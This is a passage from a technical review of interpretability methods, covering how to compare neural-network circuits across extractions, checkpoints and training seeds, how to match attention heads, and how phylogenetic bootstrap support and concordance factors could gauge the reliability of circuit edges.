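The comparison rule can also determine the result after the circuits have been extracted. Sheng and Fu compared the top-ten heads of an ordinary model and a sparse one, and random tie-breaking alone cut the measured overlap from 0.67 to 0.03. Their overlap between groups of connections was 0.16, close to its baseline of 0.155. These low scores could reflect a real difference between the two models, but the drop from 0.67 to 0.03 reflects only the change in tie-breaking.

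A separate analysis suggests that the lower figure is more accurate. Sheng and Fu adapted EAP-IG to score individual weights, then added up the scores for each head, which left no ties at the cut-off. The average Jaccard index between the two models' top-ten heads was 0.0059, against 0.0053 for random selection. Ablating the top-ranked weights raised the loss more than ablating matched random weights did in 16 of 18 cases, so the top-ranked weights were still important. The two models appear to rely on different heads, at least by this measure.

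Some conclusions changed less than the list of components did when the extraction changed. Sheng and Fu extracted circuits from three groups of models, each trained with reinforcement learning from a different earlier version, and ranked the groups by circuit size as a share of the graph. The ranking stayed the same when they repeated the extraction of their most compact type of circuit. For two broader types, it stayed the same whether they treated each head's query and key inputs as one node or two. A claim about relative size may therefore be reliable even when a claim about particular heads isn't, but two circuits of the same size can contain different components.

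### Overlap and faithfulness

Hanna and colleagues warned in 2024 that circuits that overlap heavily can still differ in faithfulness, so measuring overlap doesn't replace testing what a circuit does. A symmetric measure like the Jaccard index also gives one number for the pair, so it can't show that one circuit transfers better than the other. When Wu and colleagues tested each of their two agreement prompts with the other prompt's circuit, one circuit worked fairly well and the other reversed the model's preference, but the index is 0.126 in both directions.

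A circuit that contains nearly all of a working circuit can still have a faithfulness of zero. If information has to pass through ten edges in a row, removing one of them leaves a Jaccard index of 0.9 with the original but blocks the signal completely. Conversely, the greater-than circuits in the Llama model overlap very little but have nearly equal error rates. Overlap and faithfulness therefore have to be measured separately.

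*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes in how the network outside the circuit is ablated. A comparison of two circuits should therefore use the same ablation for both, even if different methods produced them.

Scores for single prompts can also be misleading. Faithfulness divides the circuit's effect by the full model's effect, so it can become extreme when the full model barely responds to the prompt. On one agreement prompt, Wu and colleagues found that a 31-edge circuit was 0.27 away from perfect faithfulness, while some larger circuits were about 80 away. They trace such values mainly to the small denominator. Their remedy is to add up the effects over all prompts before dividing. With $m_n$ for the circuit's score on prompt $n$, and $b_n$ and $b'_n$ for the full model's scores on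 the clean and corrupted versions, this gives

$$\frac{\sum_n (m_n - b'_n)}{\sum_n (b_n - b'_n)}.$$

Prompts on which the model hardly responds have little influence on the sum. But the sum can hide a circuit's failure on one template, so each template needs its own score.

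## Comparing circuits across checkpoints and training seeds

Checkpoints of one training run have the same components in the same places, so a researcher can compare their circuits edge by edge. Component labels don't correspond across networks trained from different seeds, so an edge in one circuit may have no obvious counterpart in the other. The researcher must first decide which components of the two networks match.

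### Roles that move during training

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through the training of Pythia, a family of open language models with 154 public checkpoints per model. They studied models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on four tasks: indirect object identification (IOI), greater-than, subject–verb agreement, and choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. At each checkpoint, they used EAP-IG to look for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance.

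One study compared each circuit's nodes with its nodes at earlier checkpoints, using a Jaccard index that gives recent checkpoints more weight. Circuits in larger models were generally more stable, while those in the two smallest models fluctuated a lot. The pronoun circuit sometimes changed considerably even late in training.

Some of this change may come from the extraction. The IOI circuits relied on only 70 prompts, and circuit size varied between checkpoints, which lowers the highest possible Jaccard index. Extracting several circuits from each checkpoint, each with a new set of prompts, would show how much of the change is real.

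Tests of individual heads give clearer evidence of change. In Pythia-160m, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Head 9 in layer 5 was the main "successor head", which raises the score of the next item in a sequence such as days or numbers. It lost this role towards the end of training, just as head 0 in layer 11 became a stronger successor head. The model's performance on the tasks stayed steady throughout.

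Tigges and colleagues then checked whether the IOI algorithm persisted through these changes. The fully trained Pythia-160m solves the task in broadly the same three steps as GPT-2 small (detection, steering and copying), except that some heads in the last step suppress the wrong name instead of boosting the right one. For each step, they measured the effect of ablating the heads with the relevant role and divided it by the effect of ablating everything that could feed into that step. They identified the heads again at each checkpoint, so a role could move to different heads without lowering the score. Once the circuit had formed, the scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, with no sudden shifts when individual heads changed roles.

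An edge-by-edge comparison would therefore show a change in the circuit even though the roles within it appear to persist. However, the evidence for a stable algorithm comes from one simple task. The scores also measure only how much each checkpoint uses the algorithm found at the end of training, so they could miss a second mechanism that operated alongside it earlier.

### Why head numbers don't carry over between training runs

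The attention heads in a layer add their outputs to the residual stream, and the order of addition doesn't matter. Swapping heads 3 and 7 of one layer, along with all their weights, therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each of 12 layers, so the heads of the same network can be ordered in $(12!)^{12}$ ways, about $10^{104}$.

Suppose we shuffle the heads within every layer of GPT-2 small and extract the same circuit from the original and the shuffled copy. An edge between heads in two different layers keeps its label with probability 1/144. The edge Jaccard index could therefore be close to zero even though the computation is unchanged.

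Layers have a fixed order, because a head in layer 5 can read the output of a head in layer 3 but not the reverse. Each layer also has just one MLP block, so MLP blocks can be matched across seeds by layer number. If an extraction method selects nearly all the MLP blocks whatever the task, circuits from two seeds will share those nodes by default, which can make the two training runs look more alike than they are.

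Low overlap between named heads is equally hard to interpret. Sheng and Fu found almost no overlap between the top heads of their ordinary and sparse models. Unless both models started from the same weights, the arbitrary numbering of heads could produce that result on its own.

### Matching the heads

To compare circuits from two seeds, a researcher has to match their heads first. This takes three steps.

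One way to measure the similarity of two attention heads from different models is to run both models on the same prompts and compare the heads' attention patterns. The patterns are directly comparable because the tokens are the same. But two heads can attend to the same word and copy different information from it. Comparing the heads' outputs would detect this difference, but separately trained models may use different coordinates for the same information, so this comparison needs a measure that allows for rotation. A third option is to ablate each head, record how its model's answer changes on every prompt, and correlate the two lists of changes.

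Raw weights are a poor basis for matching. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) describes two heads in a small transformer that could be ablated with almost no effect but had weights about as large as those of useful heads. Training put no pressure on these unused heads to converge, so they accounted for a substantial part of the weight difference between seeds.

**Solve the assignment problem.** Let $s(i,j)$ be the similarity between head $i$ in the first model and head $j$ in the second. A one-to-one matching $\pi$ gives every head a different partner, and the best one is

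$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \sum_i s(i, \pi(i)).$$

The Hungarian algorithm efficiently finds the one-to-one matching of heads with the highest total similarity. A simpler rule matches each head to its most similar counterpart, but it can match several heads to the same one. Suppose head A in one circuit has similarities of 0.9 and 0.7 to heads X and Y in the other, and head B has similarities of 0.8 and 0.3. The simpler rule matches both A and B to X. The Hungarian algorithm matches A to Y and B to X, because this gives a total similarity of 1.5, while the alternative gives only 1.2.

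To compare the edges, the researcher renames each head in the second model after its partner in the first, then computes the edge Jaccard index as usual. No published study appears to have done this for complete language-model circuits from different seeds. Existing studies compare individual heads, roles or routes between token positions.

### How matching inflates overlap

A search for the best match finds some agreement even between unrelated circuits. For example, suppose two small networks each have three heads in one layer and three in the next, and each circuit contains three of the nine possible edges from the first layer to the second, chosen at random. The heads in each layer can be matched in six ways, so the search picks the best of 36 possible matchings.

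| How the heads are matched | Mean Jaccard index of random circuits | Random pairs that become identical |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed labels | 0.23 | 1% |
| Best of the 36 matchings | 0.63 | 28% |

If the Jaccard index between two circuits is computed after choosing the best matching, the chance baseline has to be computed the same way. This means drawing random circuits of the right sizes, searching for the best matching for each pair, and then computing the overlap. In a case where random circuits average 0.23 without matching and 0.63 with it, an observed index of 0.63 is no higher than chance, although it would look high against the 0.23 baseline.

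The inflation is this large because the search chooses a matching using the same edges that are later used to score it. A matching based on attention patterns from unrelated prompts doesn't use the circuits, so the researcher can fix it in advance and apply it unchanged to the random circuits. Matching by causal effect is riskier. Suppose each circuit contains the three heads with the largest effect on a task, and the researcher pairs heads by the size of that same effect. The three heads in one circuit will then be paired with the three in the other, giving a node Jaccard index of 1 even if the heads do different things.

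The best match's similarity score also rises with the number of candidates. If the similarities between unrelated heads were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of 8 candidates would average 0.89 and the best of 64 would average 0.98.

### Attention heads in 1,210 trained models

The largest study of attention heads across training seeds, *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley et al., ICML 2026), uses the simple best-match rule. The researchers trained 24 small transformer designs, with 2, 4 or 8 layers, 50 times each, and two versions of GPT-2 small five times each. They changed only the seed between repeats.

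For each head in one model, they computed the cosine similarity between its attention patterns and those of every head in the same layer of another model, averaged over 100 prompts, and kept the highest value. The head's stability is the average of these highest values over all the other models with the same design. A stability of 1 means that each of those models has a head in that layer with the same attention patterns.

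In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, average stability was 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. The dip in the middle layers appeared across designs and was larger in deeper models. When Bali and colleagues allowed matches between heads in different layers, the scores rose slightly, which they attribute to the larger pool of candidates. Most heads' best matches were still at a similar depth.

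These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two unrelated heads would be. Bali and colleagues also compared heads within a single model, and found that heads in the early and late layers resembled their neighbours while those in the middle layers were more distinctive. The high stability in the early and late layers may therefore be partly due to almost any head there being a good match. Subtracting the average similarity of mismatched heads from the same two layers would show how much of the dip in the middle layers remains.

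Prompt length also affects the score. Stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Bali and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of interactions between tokens, but the measure itself probably contributes. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention pattern is the same in every head. If one head always attends to the current token and another always to the first, their cosine similarity on a prompt of $n$ tokens is $1/n$, or 0.2 for 5 tokens and 0.02 for 50.

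The comparison between training methods is more convincing because both use the same matching procedure. Adding weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights during training, made heads clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all models without MLP blocks, and it barely changed how well the models predicted text. Heads may therefore differ between seeds partly because of avoidable training choices.

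Bali and colleagues also found that unstable heads mattered relatively more in deeper layers, although the correlations were small and noisy. If this holds, leaving out heads without a good match could remove important parts of a circuit. The residual stream was more stable than the heads, but the team measured it with a different similarity score, so the size of the gap means little.

### Comparing roles and token positions

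A researcher can check whether both models contain a head that passes the same test, without matching individual heads. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, did this for "1-back" heads, which attend from each token to the one before. A head's 1-back score is the share of attention each token gives to the previous token, averaged over every token in the sentence except the first.

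Trott computed this score at 16 checkpoints for nine seeds each of four Pythia models, ranging from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In every model, the highest-scoring head began to specialize after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. The curves of the highest score over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same model and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Larger models developed 1-back heads slightly earlier and reached higher scores.

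The location of these heads was less consistent. In the smallest model, they tended to appear in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others. The shared timing is better evidence than the correlations, since any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not whether the models' performance depends on them.

Another approach compares which token positions exchange information, without comparing heads. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained a ten-layer transformer with three seeds to find a given digit of a number written in another base. For example, 255 in base 16 has two digits, both equal to 15. Each prompt contains a number, a base and a digit position, and the models answered 99.83% of unseen combinations correctly.

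To find a circuit, Darade and Thorat blocked attention from one token position to another and kept the connection if accuracy fell enough. They call such a connection a relation and define it by its two token positions, regardless of which heads carry it. When they left only the selected relations open, average accuracy was 93.4%.

Together, the three circuits contained 18 distinct relations, of which 17 appeared in all three, an overlap of 94%. Two seeds had all 18, and the third lacked only the relation from the tens digit of the base to the first output position. Each circuit kept about 28% of the possible relations. Three independent random selections of that size would have an overlap of about 4%.

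Darade and Thorat also repeated the search with nine combinations of thresholds for each seed. The 27 resulting sets overlapped with the 17 shared relations by 93% on average, and 21 of them contained all 17. The shared relations therefore depend little on the exact thresholds.

Some of this agreement is due to the task, because the answer depends on the digits of the number, the base and the requested position, and any successful model has to bring all of them to the output. Agreement on routes that the task doesn't require would be more informative. The comparison also ignores how the output positions combine what they receive, so three models with the same relations could still compute the answer differently. It also requires prompts with a fixed layout, which few natural sentences have.

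### What "the same circuit" could mean

These studies use different standards of sameness. Trott proposes five and treats shared function as the minimum for saying two models have the same circuit.

| Kind of correspondence | What the two circuits have in common | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Their components do the same job | Name movers appear in Pythia models of several sizes |
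| Developmental | They appear at a similar point in training | 1-back heads emerge at about 2 billion tokens |
| Positional | They occupy similar layers | 1-back heads vary in location between seeds |
| Relational | Their parts connect in similar ways | Three arithmetic models share 17 of 18 relations |
| Configurational | They have a similar geometry in the weights or activations | Little direct evidence for circuits |

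The other four correspondences add detail and can strengthen the case, but Trott doesn't consider them necessary. Trott's later essay, *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, gives the example of two heads in one layer that link adjectives to their nouns. A claim about heads 1 and 2 of layer 4 can't carry over to another training run, because the numbers are arbitrary. A claim that such heads exist, form at a certain point in training or sit at a certain depth could carry over, and each of these claims needs its own test.

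### Universality and the level of description

Universality is the idea that separately trained networks arrive at the same circuits. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish strong universality, in which similar training produces the same features and circuits every time, from weak universality, in which networks follow the same principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary ways.

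Chughtai and colleagues tested this on small networks that learn to combine two operations into one. In the main task, each operation is one of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and the network has to predict the result of applying two in a row. Mathematicians can write each rearrangement as a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices gives the combined rearrangement. There are several basic ways to do this, called irreducible representations. The researchers concluded that the networks learn some of these representations and use them to compute the answer.

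Across 50 seeds, the networks varied in which representations they used and how many. Most used two, but some used more. One of the six available representations never appeared. Chughtai and colleagues took this as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

Later work questioned whether they had identified the shared algorithm correctly. Stander and colleagues examined the same kind of network and concluded that it sorts the rearrangements into blocks called cosets and uses them to narrow down the answer. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure missing from both earlier accounts and combined the two accounts into a single explanation.

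They tested the explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network without trying every input. For 45% of the networks trained on the five-object task, the proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. The earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee. For the other 55%, the new explanation may be incomplete, or the networks may work differently, so it isn't yet clear whether all seeds learn the same algorithm.

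Researchers have proposed a similar reinterpretation of circuits for modular addition, which is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. Some networks place the two numbers on a circle and add their angles, while others average the two positions. Researchers had treated these "clock" and "pizza" circuits as different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both follow one template, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, a number within a certain range can be identified from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. According to McCracken and colleagues, groups of neurons narrow down the answer in a similar way, with each group using its own frequency.

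Whether two of these networks have the same circuit depends on the level of description. Clock and pizza networks compute their activations differently, but they may still follow the same template. A loose enough template would fit any two networks, so a template needs to make predictions that could turn out to be wrong. McCracken and colleagues' template predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus (the number at which addition wraps around), and their experimental results matched this prediction.

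### Do learned features recur?

For circuits built from learned features, the labels can change even when the language model stays the same. This is because researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network with its own training seed that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a small number of active features.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia-160M, with the same data in the same order, and matched their roughly 33,000 features one to one. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, both when they compared the weights that detect features and when they compared the weights that write them back. Only 42% of features met this standard, and 30% did in larger autoencoders trained on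 Llama 3 8B.

One-to-one matching also gives a partner to features that have no real counterpart. In one case, it paired a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations with a feature for characters inside longer words, at a similarity of 0.10. A study that treated every matched pair as equivalent would count unrelated features as shared.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 to estimate how often each feature reappears. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. The 75% isn't directly comparable with the 42%, because the two studies used different models and autoencoder sizes, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoder weights.

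Matching inflation is a much smaller problem here than for attention heads. In GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional space, the best of 16,384 random directions would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.14 to a given feature, far below the 0.7 threshold. Real features aren't random directions, but this large gap helps explain why one-to-one matching and the best-match rule gave almost the same results. The sets of features they matched had an overlap of 0.978.

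The features that rarely reappeared across seeds each had little effect on the model's predictions, but together they covered much the same region of activation space in every autoencoder. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that different seeds divide this region into features differently. Comparing the regions that two sets of features cover could therefore reveal similarity that matching individual features misses.

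Both studies examined sparse autoencoders, not the transcoders used to build attribution graphs. Transcoders are trained in a similar way, so they may well have the same problem. If they do, two attribution graphs for the same model and prompt could share few nodes just because they were built with different transcoders. Comparing two language models with separately trained transcoders would then add this variation to any difference between the models.

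### Similarity by descent and by convergence

In biology, species can share a trait because they inherited it from a common ancestor (homology) or because they acquired it separately, as birds and insects did with wings (convergence). *Measuring Neural Network Similarity* (2026), an opinion article, applies this distinction to network designs and describes the comparison as conceptual rather than literal. For trained networks, descent is closer to literal, since a later checkpoint or a fine-tuned model starts from a copy of earlier weights.

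If two checkpoints from one training run share a circuit, the circuit has persisted. This doesn't show that the task favours that circuit over others, because it may have persisted only because nothing in training pushed the model to replace it. Ten checkpoints with the same circuit are therefore not ten independent confirmations, just as ten related species that inherited a trait don't show that it evolved ten times. Finding the same circuit across ten training seeds is much better evidence that training favours it. But the models usually share their architecture and training data, so the result may not extend to other architectures or datasets.

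A role that moves to another head is an intermediate case. In Pythia-160m, one successor head weakened while another grew stronger. Training may have rebuilt the function in the second head, which would suggest that the function helps the model. Alternatively, the second head may already have had a weaker version of the role, which training only strengthened.

Similarity inherited from shared starting weights can also be mistaken for convergence. Paulo and Belrose learned that all the autoencoders in Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, had started from the same random seed. An earlier study had matched features between autoencoders for neighbouring layers of the Gemma 2 models, and Paulo and Belrose suspect that those matches depended on the shared seed.

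Because heads are numbered arbitrarily, their numbers can help show whether two models have a common ancestor. Suppose two models with 12 heads per layer use five heads with matching roles, each in a different layer. If the models were trained separately, the chance that each of the five heads has the same number in both models is $1/12^5$, or about 1 in 250,000. Agreement found without realigning the heads therefore suggests that the models' weights have a common origin.

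A comparison of circuits from two fine-tuned copies of a model should also include the circuit from the original model. Edges that appear in all three circuits were probably inherited. Edges that appear in both copies' circuits but not in the original's are better evidence that fine-tuning favours them, provided they reappear when the extraction is repeated.

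## Support values for individual edges

When two extractions agree on most edges but not all, a researcher needs to know which edges to trust. Biologists have the same problem with the splits of an evolutionary tree, and they usually give each split a support value, the share of repeated analyses in which it appears. This share is just as easy to compute for the edges of a circuit, but biologists have argued for years about how to interpret support values.

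### Resampling columns, then prompts

Felsenstein (1985), in *Confidence Limits on Phylogenies*, applied to trees the same bootstrap resampling that Méloux and colleagues later used on prompts. For an alignment with $n$ columns, the biologist

1. draws $n$ columns at random with replacement, so that some columns occur several times and others not at all, while every species stays in;
2. builds a tree from the new alignment with the same method as before;
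3. repeats both steps many times;
4. counts the share of the new trees that contain each split.

A given column is missing from a resample with probability $(1 - 1/n)^n$, or about 37%. If three columns support a split and none conflict with it, the split disappears only when all three are missing, which happens about 5% of the time. So three such columns are enough for 95% support, the level Felsenstein treats as statistically significant.

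For circuits, prompts take the place of columns. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 prompts, each with its corrupted partner. The researcher draws 1,000 pairs with replacement, extracts a circuit from them with the same settings and size as before, and does this 100 times. If an edge appears in 82 of the 100 circuits, its support is 82%.

That figure has a Monte Carlo error, which comes from using a limited number of resamples. For support $s$ and $B$ resamples, the standard error is

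$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{B}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.82 \times 0.18}{100}} \approx 0.038.$$

With unlimited resamples, the support would probably lie between 74% and 90%. Using 1,000 resamples reduces the standard error to 1.2 percentage points. Simmons and Norton (2014) report that biologists typically use 100 to 1,000 resamples, and cite a calculation that estimating a support of 95% to within one percentage point takes 1,825. Extra resamples make the estimate more precise for the same 1,000 prompts, but they don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only those prompts.

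With ACDC, 100 resamples require 100 full extractions. Resampling takes much less compute with EAP and EAP-IG, because an edge's score is an average over prompts. The researcher can store each prompt's scores once and recompute the averages, weighting each prompt by how often it was drawn. Felsenstein used the same shortcut in 1985, giving each column a weight such as 2, 1 or 0 instead of rewriting the alignment.

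Support values show whether a circuit has a core of reliable edges, which an average Jaccard index does not. Suppose 200-edge circuits from different resamples share 144 edges on average, for a Jaccard index of 0.56. The circuit might have a core of 144 edges that appear in every resample, with the other 56 edges different each time. Or it might have no such core, with 278 edges that each appear in 72% of resamples.

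*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) counted how often each edge appeared in repeated extractions from vision transformers. It classed an edge as stable if it appeared in more than 90% of runs, borderline from 50% to 90%, and unstable below 50%. Stability rose steadily with the number of images.

### When prompts are not independent

The bootstrap assumes that the columns are independent. Felsenstein considered correlated characters the most serious challenge to the method in practice. If 50 characters carry only as much information as 30 independent ones, the resampled trees will vary too little and the support will be too high.

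Prompts made from templates have the same problem. Wang and colleagues generated their 100,000 IOI prompts from 15 templates. Suppose an edge is in the circuit only because of one template. Every resample of individual prompts will include many from that template, so the edge's support will be close to 100%. If the researcher resamples whole templates instead, 36% of resamples will omit that template, and the edge's support can't be much above 64%. The second figure is the relevant one for a claim about the task in general, because the model might not use the edge at all on new templates.

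A few unusual prompts can also produce high support. If each of three prompts out of 1,000 has a large enough score to bring an edge into the circuit on its own, the edge will have 95% support, even if it does nothing on the other 997. Checking how many prompts contribute to the average would reveal this.

The extraction procedure can also make support artificially low. Simmons and Norton warn that this can happen when a poor tree search misses the best tree for a resample. It can also happen with ACDC when two edges do the same job, because ACDC may drop whichever it tests first. If the testing order is random, each edge might have only 50% support even though every circuit contains one of them.

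### What 82% support means

Biologists have interpreted support values in at least three ways: as the chance of getting the same result from new data, as the chance that the result is true, and as a confidence level from a statistical test. *An Empirical Test of Bootstrapping as a Method for Assessing Confidence* (Hillis and Bull, 1993) checked the first two interpretations with computer simulations and a phylogeny grown in the laboratory.

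They found support too imprecise to be of much use as a measure of repeatability. A simple model shows why. Suppose an edge's true average score is 0.92 standard errors above the cut-off for entering the circuit, so that 82% of new prompt sets would include it. The measured score varies between prompt sets. If it is one standard error too low, the bootstrap gives a support of 47%, and if it is one standard error too high, 97%. About a third of prompt sets would give support outside this range.

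Support values usually underestimated the chance that a group of species was real. When rates of change were equal, the tree was symmetric and at most 20% of characters changed along each internal branch, support of 70% or more usually meant at least a 95% chance that the group was real. But when rates of change were very fast or very unequal, support above 50% overestimated that chance. Nobody has established similar conditions for circuits, so the 70% figure can't be carried over to them.

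Efron, Halloran and Holmes (1996), in *Bootstrap Confidence Levels for Phylogenetic Trees*, denied that the bootstrap is biased downwards. A tree from the original data contains one round of sampling error, but a tree from resampled data contains two, so it matches the true tree less often. In the edge model, 82% of prompt sets correctly include the edge, yet its average support over all prompt sets is 74%. Efron and colleagues argue for using the difference between the resampled and original trees to estimate the difference between the original and true trees.

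Support can be interpreted in two ways. If all possible true values were equally plausible beforehand, it would be roughly the Bayesian probability that the split is real. It can also be read as a confidence level from a hypothesis test, but the two can differ when the boundary between "in the tree" and "not in the tree" is curved. In one example, the estimate lies 1.5 standard errors from the boundary. With a straight boundary, support and the confidence level are both 93.3%. When the "not in the tree" region is a disc, support is 94.9% but the confidence level is 91.4%.

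A second round of resampling can correct for this. The analyst adjusts the data until they lie exactly on the boundary, resamples from there, and finds the share $c$ of resamples that contain the split. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the approximate correction is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{confidence}) \approx \Phi^{-1}(\text{support}) - 2\,\Phi^{-1}(c).$$

A straight boundary gives $c = 0.5$ and no correction. Efron and colleagues applied a slightly more elaborate formula to a tree of malaria parasites, which lowered the support value for one group from 96.2% to 93.8% and raised another from 77.5% to 87.5%. The correction took about 20 times as much computation as ordinary support values. Stored prompt scores would make it practical for EAP circuits, but no published circuit study seems to have tried it.

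For an edge with 82% support, the simple model with a straight boundary gives these answers:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How often would more resamples of the same prompts include the edge? | 82% |
| How likely is its true average score to be above the cut-off, if all values were equally plausible beforehand? | 82% |
| How likely is a new set of prompts to include it, on the same assumption? | 74% |
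| Does it pass a one-sided test at the 5% level? | No, $p = 0.18$ |

The equal-plausibility assumption tends to overstate the probability that an edge belongs in a circuit. Most edges in a network have low scores, so there are usually more edges just below the cut-off than just above it. An edge with 82% support is therefore somewhat less than 82% likely to belong. Even a correct probability would only be the probability that the edge's average score under the chosen extraction method is above the cut-off, which doesn't establish that the model uses the edge for the task.

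### Credit for near matches

Felsenstein's count treats a split as absent if even one leaf is on the wrong side, which makes it a severe test for large trees. Suppose a split has 50 leaves on each side, and each leaf has a 1% chance of landing on the wrong side in a resampled tree. If the errors are independent, the exact split will appear in only about 37% of resampled trees, even though each tree misplaces one leaf on average.

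Lemoine and colleagues (2018), in *Renewing Felsenstein's Phylogenetic Bootstrap in the Era of Big Data*, replaced the yes-or-no count with a gradual one, the transfer bootstrap. Let $p$ be the number of leaves on the smaller side of a split, and let $\delta_b$ be the smallest number of leaves that must change sides to turn it into some split of resampled tree $b$. The transfer support over $B$ trees is

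$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left(1 - \frac{\delta_b}{p-1}\right).$$

The divisor is $p-1$ because moving all but one of those leaves produces a single-leaf split, which every tree contains. In the 50-leaf example, transfer support is about 98%.

If leaf 1 of the 20-leaf caterpillar tree moves to the far end in half the resamples, the split between leaves 1–10 and 11–20 has an ordinary support of 50%. Its transfer support is 94%, because the split is one leaf away from a match whenever leaf 1 moves.

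*Distribution and Asymptotic Behavior of the Phylogenetic Transfer Distance* shows that transfer support is close to 0 in large trees if the data contain no signal, so giving credit for near matches doesn't make random agreement look meaningful in those trees. The method can also identify the leaves that keep moving, which may be worth studying. In virus data, for example, they can be recombinant sequences, which combine genetic material from different strains.

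Single edges need this correction less, because each edge has only two ends, so a larger network doesn't automatically make an exact match harder. Complete paths are more like the deep splits of a large tree. If a path has ten edges and each reappears independently 95% of the time, the whole path reappears only about 60% of the time.

Partial credit could still help with redundant edges. If two heads alternate in the same role, a transfer-style score could count an edge to one as a near match for an edge to the other. A researcher would have to define "near" in advance, perhaps by layer or by measured function. The score would also need a chance baseline, since a circuit with thousands of edges contains a near match for almost any edge. Transfer support appears to be untested on circuits.

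### High support, few individual witnesses

Biologists often join hundreds of genes into one alignment before building a tree. Bootstrap support then shows how stable the combined tree is, but not how many genes agree with it. *New Methods to Calculate Concordance Factors for Phylogenomic Datasets* (Minh, Hahn and Lanfear, 2020) provides two measures of this agreement. The gene concordance factor of a branch is the percentage of decisive gene trees that contain it. A gene tree is decisive if it includes enough of the relevant species to test the branch. The site concordance factor is the percentage of decisive alignment columns that support the branch.

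Support and concordance can differ widely. *A Comprehensive Phylogenomic Framework for Cycads (Cycadales)* combines 1,409 stretches of DNA to build a tree of cycads, an old group of seed plants. Although 70% of the branching points have bootstrap support of at least 95%, the median gene concordance factor is only 3.2%. Cycads evolve slowly and many species separated in quick succession, so most individual gene trees contain too little information to resolve the branch, rather than favouring a particular rival. Average concordance among individual alignment columns is 40.3%, above the 33% expected by chance with three possible arrangements.

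An edge can likewise have high support in a circuit averaged over many prompts yet appear in few single-prompt circuits. Suppose an edge in GPT-2 small has a true average score of 1, nearly all others average 0, and every score has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts. A 200-edge circuit from one prompt has a cut-off of about 2.7, because some of the 32,491 edges will reach that score by chance. The edge with an average of 1 reaches the cut-off on only 4% of prompts. Averaging over 1,000 prompts makes the noise much smaller, so the cut-off falls to about 0.09 and the edge is included every time.

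Another edge might score 10 on every prompt from one template and 0 on prompts from nine others. It too averages 1 and has support near 100%, but it appears in only 10% of single-prompt circuits. To tell the two edges apart, a researcher can average the scores within each template and extract one circuit per template. The first edge will appear in all ten circuits and the second in only one.

This template count would be the closest equivalent of a gene concordance factor. A template could count as decisive if the full model responds clearly to its prompts, since prompts on which the model fails can't show which edges it uses to succeed. The reuse score in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measures something similar, but for components and single prompts instead of edges and templates.

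A low concordance factor therefore limits the claims an edge can support, but it is not a reason to discard the edge. Sharma and Kumar (2025) warn in *Robust and Efficient Confidence Limits for Phylogenomic Inference of Organismal Relationships* that the standard bootstrap can give too much support to wrong groupings when combined genes carry different signals. Pooling prompt templates carries the same risk, so a claim that an edge serves a whole task needs both high support and agreement between templates.

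### A bootstrap filter for edge scores

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) used the bootstrap in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* to choose edges for a circuit-finding competition based on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). They noticed that some EAP-IG scores changed sign between samples of prompts, so an edge seemed to help the task in one sample and hurt it in another. On IOI in GPT-2, this happened to 9.1% of edges with non-negligible scores across ten samples.

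To remove unreliable edges, they resampled the prompts $\tau = 10$ times and calculated each edge's mean score $\mu_e$ and standard deviation $\sigma_e$ over the resamples. They kept an edge if the whole interval

$$\mu_e \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{\tau}}$$

lay beyond a fixed threshold on the positive or negative side. They describe this as a 95% confidence interval, but it is too narrow to be one for the edge's true score. Each resample has as many prompts as the original dataset, so $\sigma_e$ already estimates the standard error of the score. Efron and colleagues use the bootstrap standard deviation in exactly this way, without dividing it. Dividing by $\sqrt{\tau}$ leaves only the simulation error in $\mu_e$, which would disappear with unlimited resamples.

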